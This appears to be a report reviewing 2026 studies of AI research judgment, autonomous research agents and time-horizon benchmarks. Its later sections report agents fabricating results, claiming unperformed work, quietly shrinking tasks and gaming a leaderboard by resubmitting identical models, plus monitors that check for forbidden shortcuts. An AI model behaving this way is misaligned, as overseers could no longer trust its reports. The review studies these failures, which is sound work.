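Six models did this for seven papers, each working once alone and once as a team of several copies. They proposed 415 experiments, of which the judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Because the papers were recent, "new" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. In a later review, the three auditing models also rated 73 of the 194 as going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of those 73.

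Many of the other proposals were predictable. Kanke asked each model to list obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the 415 experiments matched something on those lists. One paper included an argument that its method was correct. The four larger models, alone and in teams, all proposed the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

The models' rankings added little. A model's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well (a difference of 3 points, 95% interval −8 to 15). The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

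The models may still have shown judgment in the order they wrote their experiments. If a model writes its best idea first, a separate ranking can't add much. However, 61% of the experiments that models wrote first were on the lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for safe experiments. The models also knew that every experiment would run, and they might have ranked more carefully if only their first choice had received computing time.

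Kanke also tested whether models could predict their own results, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. Always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers gives 0.240. The models did better, at 0.192, but a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments. Reading the code and searching the literature therefore gave the proposing model no measurable advantage.

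Passing the threshold was a poor measure of success. Four runs on one paper tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewing models counted all four results as support for it. The models running the experiments had set the threshold at 5 percentage points in three of the runs, which passed, and at 8 in the fourth, which failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so their experiments failed more often even though they were no worse.

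Working in teams made no clear difference, even though it might have offered some of the benefits of the human discussions in TASTE. In each team, two copies of the model drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final five. Out of five experiments, teams proposed 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single models did, but the interval from −0.10 to 1.52 includes zero.

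The main weakness of *rTaste* is that models supplied all the verdicts. Two of the three auditors were among the six models tested, and no human researcher proposed experiments for comparison. The auditors saw the results, which is an advantage over judging untested proposals. But the study measures how well models agree with other models, and the models may all undervalue the same kinds of experiment.

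### Is a good idea one that other researchers also had?

Another way to assess a model's ideas is to compare them with what researchers later published. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to papers published before 2026 in four fields of computer science. The models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with papers that appeared between January and August 2026.

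They first compared citations. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 20 sources, a paper cites 30 and they have 5 in common, the overlap is 5/45, or 11%. The citation score combines each proposal's overlap with its closest paper and each paper's overlap with its closest proposal, so a model can't score well by writing many proposals about one small part of the field.

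To compare ideas, they divided each proposal and paper into five parts: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then judged whether a paper matched the most similar proposals on each part. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has weight −log₂ p. The weight is 1 if half of the papers have such a match and 5 if one in 32 do.

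Even human papers don't often match each other. When Zhong and colleagues compared them with one another, they scored between 16% and 21% on citations and between 11% and 14% on ideas, depending on the field. The models reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas, or raw scores of about 5% and 2%. The gap remained large even when the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

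The models are clearly poor at anticipating what a field will publish, but this doesn't show that they are poor at judging research. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the published papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout had matched more of the published ideas than any other model, yet its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched far fewer, but its proposals got 46.9, close to the published papers' 49.5. One possible reason is that vague ideas are easier to match. Published papers that no proposal matched were rated about as highly (49.0) as those that were matched (50.0).

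Zhong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the unmatched proposals are weak ideas more than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers scored these proposals 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched proposals and about 71 for the published papers. The scores are some evidence for this view, but reviewers may have marked down text that sounded artificial. They suspected a machine had written 86% of the proposals, compared with 39% of the papers. Also, researchers usually publish an idea only after it has worked, while the proposals include ideas that a researcher would have tried and dropped.

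*IdeaTaste* also argues that models find the right directions but not the right approaches. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received assigned topics and could see earlier proposals, it covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers in one field worked with, but only about half of the combinations. In a comparison of individual papers in machine-learning systems, the same model reached on average only about 5% of the human level on problems, 3% on approaches and 1% on research plans. It was far behind even on problems, so the paper doesn't show that models choose problems well. The six models also did not include the strongest ones available, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

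### Better designs, but not better questions

A reader may prefer one proposal to another for its question, its design or both. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated the two with a test called SnyderBench. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model did this 15 times after reading summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist who was Hall's doctoral adviser.

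Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a shortened version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They answered two questions:

- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
- If nobody knew the answers yet, which study would teach us more about something important?

On design, graders preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time. But since January 2026, almost every new model from the two companies has beaten his published designs. The early models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which mixes the policy's effect with the effects of every other difference between the states. The newer ones suggest using natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For example, a researcher might compare districts where a candidate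 narrowly won with districts where a similar candidate narrowly lost, because such districts are otherwise much alike.

The graders saw only the written designs, which may favour the models because a proposal, unlike a published study, doesn't have to use data that exist or overcome the problems that arise during the work. Some of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and methods have improved since then. Beating them is therefore less impressive than beating a new proposal from a leading researcher.

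Recent models still mostly lost on the second question, about importance. This fits with models doing better on TasteVal, where the problems are fixed, than on TASTE. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a clear enough concept for a model to aim at. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, but the graders weren't told the source, so this could have affected their judgments only if they could tell from the text whether a person wrote it.

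The overall result can be meaningful even when graders disagree, because they may share a weak preference that shows up only over many comparisons. If the graders had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the comparisons. Suppose instead that every grader has a 60% chance of preferring Snyder's question in any pair. Two graders would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the models would lose 60% of the time. The AI graders might also have had a clearer preference than the people.

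### When the experts disagree

A model may agree poorly with experts because its judgment is bad, because the experts make mistakes, or because no answer is right. A simple calculation shows how much the experts' mistakes matter. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

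The safety researchers' initial agreement of 53% gives a q of about 62%. Even a model that was always right would then agree with a given researcher on only about 62% of pairs, so a score of 60% would be almost perfect.

For the 77% agreement on the final TASTE benchmark, q is about 87%, so a perfect model would score about 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. Filtering the judgments therefore made TASTE a much more informative test, but it also removed the close calls, which researchers often face when choosing between several good projects.

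The calculation assumes that researchers make mistakes independently, but people who have trained together and read the same papers may make the same mistakes. They would then often agree even when they were wrong, and a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing with them.

It also assumes that one proposal really is better. Two researchers who apply their own priorities perfectly could disagree half the time without either making a mistake. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 32% of cases, somebody had misread a proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. In another 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about how widely a technique would work, and an experiment could settle many of those disputes. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality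 differently. Those disputes may have no correct answer, so a model can at most learn whose priorities to follow.

Asking the same researchers to judge the same pairs again a month later would help separate mistakes from differences in values. A researcher who usually repeats her choices but often disagrees with colleagues probably has different priorities. If she often changes her choices, her judgments are noisy.

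Every standard in these studies could penalise a model for good judgment in some cases.

| Study | What counts as a good choice | How good judgment could lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The preference of a confident researcher after a discussion | The researcher has different priorities |
| Trehan and Chopra | The next step that the authors suggested | The authors kept a better idea to themselves |
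| Hall and Myers | The preferences of graders who read short proposals | The graders can't agree on what matters |
| Zhong and colleagues | Similarity to papers from the following eight months | Nobody else pursued the idea |
| Kanke | The verdicts of AI auditors on finished experiments | The auditors undervalue unusual experiments |
| Si and colleagues | Expert reviews of finished projects | A sound idea fails through bad luck |

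Finished projects give the best evidence because reviewers can see what happened, but completing them takes a lot of work. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who worked more than 4,400 hours in total, and the results were still inconclusive about whether the model's ideas or the experts' were better.

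## What happens when agents run a whole open-ended project?

AI agents can now do all the practical work of a research project, from literature search to finished manuscript. But experts have rejected the results when the question is open. Agents do much better when a program can score every idea they try. An agent that runs a whole project also has to notice when its plan is failing, and neither TasteVal nor TASTE fully tests this ability.

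### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agent wrote. In this "shadow evaluation", the agent can't look up the findings because they are unpublished, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

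Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Suppose a hospital uses such a model and its mix of patients gradually changes. The alarm has to go off when the predictions get worse, before anyone knows the right answers, and stay silent when the change is harmless, such as a switch from pounds to kilograms.

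Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and lets it work for days. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of credits for its own reasoning, separate credits for processors, and web access. Each agent could also request reviews of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the paper.

The authors scored the two papers at 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data, the conclusions and the writing, which one of them described as "dense and heavily hedged". But the literature reviews impressed them, and they found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early approaches.

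The engineering also went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired the rented machines that crashed, and the only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues had expected worse. Before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

### Where the projects went wrong

The agent working on personality planned about 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. After five hours it had tried one, seen a modest positive result and settled on it. It also set out to show that training a trait changes behaviour the training didn't cover, but it dropped this goal after one early test. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, attributed the failure largely to the agent's training texts, which were few and partly handwritten.

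The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and dropped them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so it was probably right to drop them. But it wrongly concluded from a few failures that no other signal could work either. It recommended a simpler alarm, which it had tested mostly on artificially altered data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on the artificial changes and only 0.60 on real ones.

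| What the agents did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Gave up ideas, or accepted them, after tests on small or artificial data | Judgment |
| Drew a general conclusion from a few failed attempts | Judgment |
| Never went back to the start after the first day | Judgment |
| Answered serious criticism with caveats | Judgment |
| Spent only about 35% and 40% of their reasoning credits | Awareness of resources |
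| Declared one paper finished seven hours before the deadline | Awareness of resources |
| Cut short the exploration they had been told to do | Instruction-following |
| Exceeded the page limit, and in one run never used the best reviewing tool | Instruction-following |

Only the failures of judgment bear directly on whether coding practice carries over to research, and they overlap with the other kinds of failure. An agent that stops exploring after five hours is ignoring an instruction, but a good researcher wouldn't have needed the instruction. An agent may leave money unspent because it doesn't realise how much it could do in seven hours, or because it can't think of an experiment worth running. The agent may also have written the negative paper on the alarm partly because it had to submit something and couldn't report that it had failed.

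The agents' clearest failure of judgment was in how they handled criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. For example, Africa criticized the agent for hand-picking its traits, as did the agent's last self-review. But the self-reviews listed such fundamental problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The personality agent did run several experiments that a review had called for, one of which overturned its main claim. Otherwise, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added qualifications.

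This could partly be a habit of style. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra softened between 7% and 33% of the claims in papers it rewrote, depending on the prompt. But that model comes from a different company, and a habit of adding caveats doesn't explain why the agents kept the same weak design.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no new contribution. It did find real data to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. Spending the money so quickly partly explains the weak results, because the agent had little left when it began to test its best idea properly.

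### Two cases and two interested reviewers

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on half of such projects, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the verdicts because both agents made similar mistakes on unrelated questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which would be an unfair reason to reject a different answer to the same question. But most of the objections don't depend on that preference. The AI reviewers, which had no paper to defend, raised many of the same objections, though they were somewhat milder and usually recommended a weak reject.

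A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and used far more processor time. A good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject, but probably would not have dropped every idea on the first day. The study therefore shows that agents fall short of a professional standard, but not how they compare with people who have the same resources.

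The failures may also come partly from OpenClaw. Its bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team about the study, points out that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the surrounding program as much as on the model. This explanation best fits the forgotten instructions and unspent credits. It is less convincing for the choice of data, since the second program did better on that point but still produced weak experiments.

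Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and the logs they could release so that others can check their interpretation. They disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or got stuck on their first approach.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

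*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied many more projects in less depth. Its system, ResearchArena, gives an agent a broad computer science topic, such as computer vision or operating systems, and short guidelines for each stage. The agent chooses a question, runs the experiments, writes the paper and revises it. Three agents each attempted 13 topics three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

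Zhang, Wang and colleagues assessed each paper in three ways. An AI reviewer read only the manuscript, then the three agents reviewed it with access to the code and logs, and then two of the researchers inspected everything. Both sets of AI reviews used a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
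| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. But the reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted ICLR submissions an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

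The last three rows of the table correspond to their three failure modes. Fabricated results, which include invented references, are a matter of honesty more than research judgment. Missing experiments can come from an overly ambitious plan. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per project, while Codex planned 5.7. Limited experiments, such as those using a single small dataset or a single run of a random process, most resemble the failures in the shadow evaluations. Codex reported its results honestly but often presented its work as a pilot study, which let it make cautious claims on little evidence.

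Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether better hardware would help by having Codex repeat the eight topics that need GPUs on much more powerful GPUs. Its average score with code and logs was 4.26, compared with 4.51 before. They conclude that experimental design, not computing power, is the bottleneck. The test covers only Codex, which planned the fewest experiments of the agents, so the conclusion may not hold for an agent that plans more. Still, it is consistent with the shadow evaluations, where agents left credits unspent that they could have used to run more experiments.

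### Have newer models done better?

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with newer models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on 15 follow-up projects, mostly proposed by scientists from American national laboratories. In one project, the agents had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. Each scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents saw all of these in advance. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped too early.

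None of the 135 papers met every condition, but they were not necessarily equally bad, since missing a single condition was enough to fail. The check for honest reporting failed 114 of them, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Opus 5.5 on four and the other six agents on none. Since GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, its lead may be partly due to bias towards its own papers. In the logs, Lee and colleagues found agents that checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach and made the task smaller without saying so. The last two behaviours resemble what the Opus 4.8 agents did in the shadow evaluations.

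*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about societal problems, and all five runs led to a finished paper. Outside AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop, which is a lower bar than the main conference. The agent also used criticism better than the agents in the shadow evaluations did, changing its comparisons or measurements in every run after a critique from another model. However, the reviewers saw only the manuscripts, and manuscript-only review overrated the papers in ResearchArena.

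In Fujimura's development runs, the choice of question also depended heavily on a person's instructions. An earlier model, given no subject area and no procedure for choosing, listed two candidate questions and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of the 15 candidates in one run were about topics such as storage and caching, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage. Adding a sentence about societal problems changed almost all the candidates. The final system used about 2,400 words of instructions on choosing a question, so its results reflect how well it follows a good procedure more than how well it chooses problems unaided.

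*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' decisions with those in 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Across 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reach the papers' key decisions. A different decision isn't necessarily worse, so this is weaker evidence than a review of the finished work.

### Projects with a score to raise

Agents have beaten human researchers on projects with a measurable target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including flattery, deception and obeying malicious prompts. The agents used Opus 4.8, the same model as in the main shadow evaluations. Five of them worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

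1. The agent reads a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts.
2. It writes a short paper that describes a new training method, before it has any results.
3. Monitoring models check that the code matches the paper and doesn't use forbidden shortcuts, such as benchmark data.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

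Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on one benchmark and from 0.5 to 0.6 on another, the method has closed 0.8 of the gap to a perfect score of 1 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one.

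The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top method for each fault also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every case. But the improvement was often far from complete. In two further runs on flattery, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Some methods may also have damaged the model's general abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that significantly reduced these abilities, but their tests could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and five of them caused drops of 9.5 to 12 points. The paper's other version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, accordingly describes general ability as "largely" preserved.

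For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a result and couldn't improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general abilities, so the best human idea was easy to beat. The result is good evidence that agents can find useful methods by trying many, but it doesn't show that an agent's first idea is better than a researcher's.

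*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed human researchers. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they could use the resulting model's performance as a score to improve.

### Does the measurable target explain the difference?

The main shadow evaluations and the work on the ten faults both used Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the better outcome. A measurable target is the most obvious difference, but there are several others.

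| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an idea | The agent's own experiments and AI reviews | A score from a separate program after each attempt |
| Choice of test data | The agent | The researchers |
| Amount of searching | One agent, a handful of ideas | Five agents, about 150 scored methods per fault |
| What counted as success | A paper fit for a leading conference | A higher score than the original model or a human idea |
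| What people had | Months of work | Up to eight hours and no trial runs |

Some of these differences come from the target. In the shadow evaluations, the agents tested ideas on poor data and believed the results. The agents working on the ten faults couldn't make that mistake in the final scoring, because the researchers had chosen the benchmarks and checked examples from each by hand. These agents could also give up on an idea more easily, since each attempt began in a fresh session and the leaderboard showed which methods worked. On two of the faults, they switched to another kind of training once it scored better.

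A score can also make the choice of starting point less important. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran 30 searches that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents weren't especially inventive either. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same approach from earlier literature. With enough attempts, they could succeed without being good at picking the best idea in advance.

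But the other differences probably matter too. Beating an untested idea is much easier than writing a paper for a leading conference, and an agent that needed two days for each attempt could make only a few. The TasteVal runs with a hidden score are a cleaner comparison because the tasks stayed the same. They tentatively suggest that the target accounts for part of the difference.

A score can also encourage bad research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caught 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods the agents submitted. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, and one of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard.

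A measurable goal isn't enough for a good paper either. About half of the projects in *Into the Unknown* study how a method behaves or test whether a hypothesis is true, and have no single number to improve. Others have one, such as the number of random samples a training method needs. The agents failed on both kinds, mostly because they made claims in their papers that their records didn't support. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's monitors checked each paper against its code before training, and a separate program supplied the results, so their agents had far fewer chances to make such claims.

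## Are models further ahead in coding than in research, and what would that show?

Models do much better on coding benchmarks than on the tasks researchers at AI companies give them. At the same success rate, the benchmark tasks are roughly 10 to 20 times longer. Much of that difference could come from missing background knowledge, vague goals and demanding reviewers rather than weak research judgment. Even a clear difference in judgment wouldn't show whether coding practice transfers, because outsiders don't know what else the companies train their models on.

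### Comparing at the same success rate

The usual measure of coding ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs a model on the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

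A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Comparing that 50% horizon with an 80% horizon from real work would show a tenfold gap even if the model did equally well on both.

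METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on its benchmark. The writer Ramez Naam has estimated 80% horizons for real research tasks from data that OpenAI and Google published. In September he put OpenAI's at roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026. His November essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Mythos Preview's benchmark horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's, but it is an Anthropic model and the other two companies were using their own.

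Naam himself reports larger gaps, of 33 and 41 times. He compares real work with projected horizons for newer models. His projections use a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The rule is based on models METR had already tested and may not hold for later ones. He also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, so the gap would be wider without that adjustment.

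OpenAI published its own success rates in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, and in a November update with the same main title. The first two rows of the table come from the update, and the last two are rough estimates based on those rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
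| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimates use the same kind of curve as METR's. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges of task length are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Each success rate p is converted into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In October the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, so each doubling of task length lowers them by 0.46. A 50% success rate has log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours. An 80% rate has log-odds of 1.39, which the curve reaches about 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours.

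On these estimates, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate is fragile because 16 minutes is much shorter than the tasks in the calculation. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% estimate would be 24 minutes, while the 50% estimate would barely change. But a flat 80% horizon is plausible, because if a fifth of all requests were too unclear for anybody to complete, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

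The gap at a 50% success rate is about as large. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's latest results, which found that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is METR's usual 50% figure and a week is 40 hours, it is 18 times the October estimate for OpenAI's research tasks. Estimates for such long tasks are less certain than for short ones. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) used took eight hours or more, though METR has since added longer ones.

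The gap may also be growing. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's horizon, whereas the table implies about five months for OpenAI's 50% horizon. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its rates may have changed partly because researchers now delegate different tasks. The rates overstate progress if researchers have learned what agents do well, but understate it if they have started to delegate messier problems of the same length.

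### Missing context, messy goals and strict review

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why last night's training run did worse than the one before. She knows a colleague changed the data on Tuesday and one chart is always wrong for the first hour. The agent would have to discover both facts, as would a skilled programmer who joined the company that morning.

METR's task lengths reflect how long the work takes people more like the newcomer. According to Naam, METR recognised that a specialist could often finish the same tasks much faster, up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes could correspond to as little as 19 minutes on OpenAI's scale, close to the 16 minutes Naam found. But the right correction could be much smaller, because ten is the top of the range and OpenAI defines its lengths only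 as the estimated time a human would take.

Real goals are also less clear than those in METR's benchmark, whose tasks the newsletter Understanding AI describes as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". METR has acknowledged differences between its tasks and real ones in a list that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the benchmark. A program scores every task, which reduces the need for value judgments. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake.

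Some of these differences involve judgment. Working out what a colleague wants from a vague request is close to choosing a research problem, and making good use of a small computing budget is part of experimental judgment. Other differences don't involve judgment, such as unfamiliarity with the company's storage system. An agent that has never seen that system may fail because it lacks a fact, and a page of documentation might fix that without any training.

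A solution counts on a benchmark if it passes the check, but a researcher may reject working code because it is slow or because nobody else could maintain it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

OpenAI's method could also miss failures of judgment. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Requests to fix a crash usually have a clear outcome, but requests to suggest a better research direction often don't, so the published rates may include few of the latter.

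The results for different kinds of work don't fit a simple story in which agents are good at code and bad at everything else.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Agents succeed at analysis more than twice as often as they do at writing code for inference and serving systems, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If weak judgment were the main obstacle, they should do better at the coding. But the coding tasks may just be longer, and the code has to work inside a large existing system. Success at analysis may also be easier to claim, because a mistaken explanation of a chart is harder to notice than a crash. Still, the table suggests that much of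 the gap between benchmarks and real work exists within coding itself.

### Tasks designed to test more than coding

METR has tried to reduce these differences by adding harder kinds of tasks to its own tests. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Entrants know the goal and can measure success by training time, but they have to find new ways to reduce it. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

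The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared agents with these volunteers. METR used interviews and a model's estimates to calculate that people need about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. It then let six models work from one of the latest records, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At the human rate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000.

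METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement, and agents achieve more than people only on smaller budgets. A missing goal or an overly picky reviewer can't explain why the agents fell behind here, so the result is better evidence of a real research gap than OpenAI's success rates. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The volunteers also know the project well, and they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which gave them experience that the agents lacked.

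Better models might narrow this gap quickly. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 came close to the human experts and several newer models passed them.

On 20 November, METR published tests with less clear goals in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

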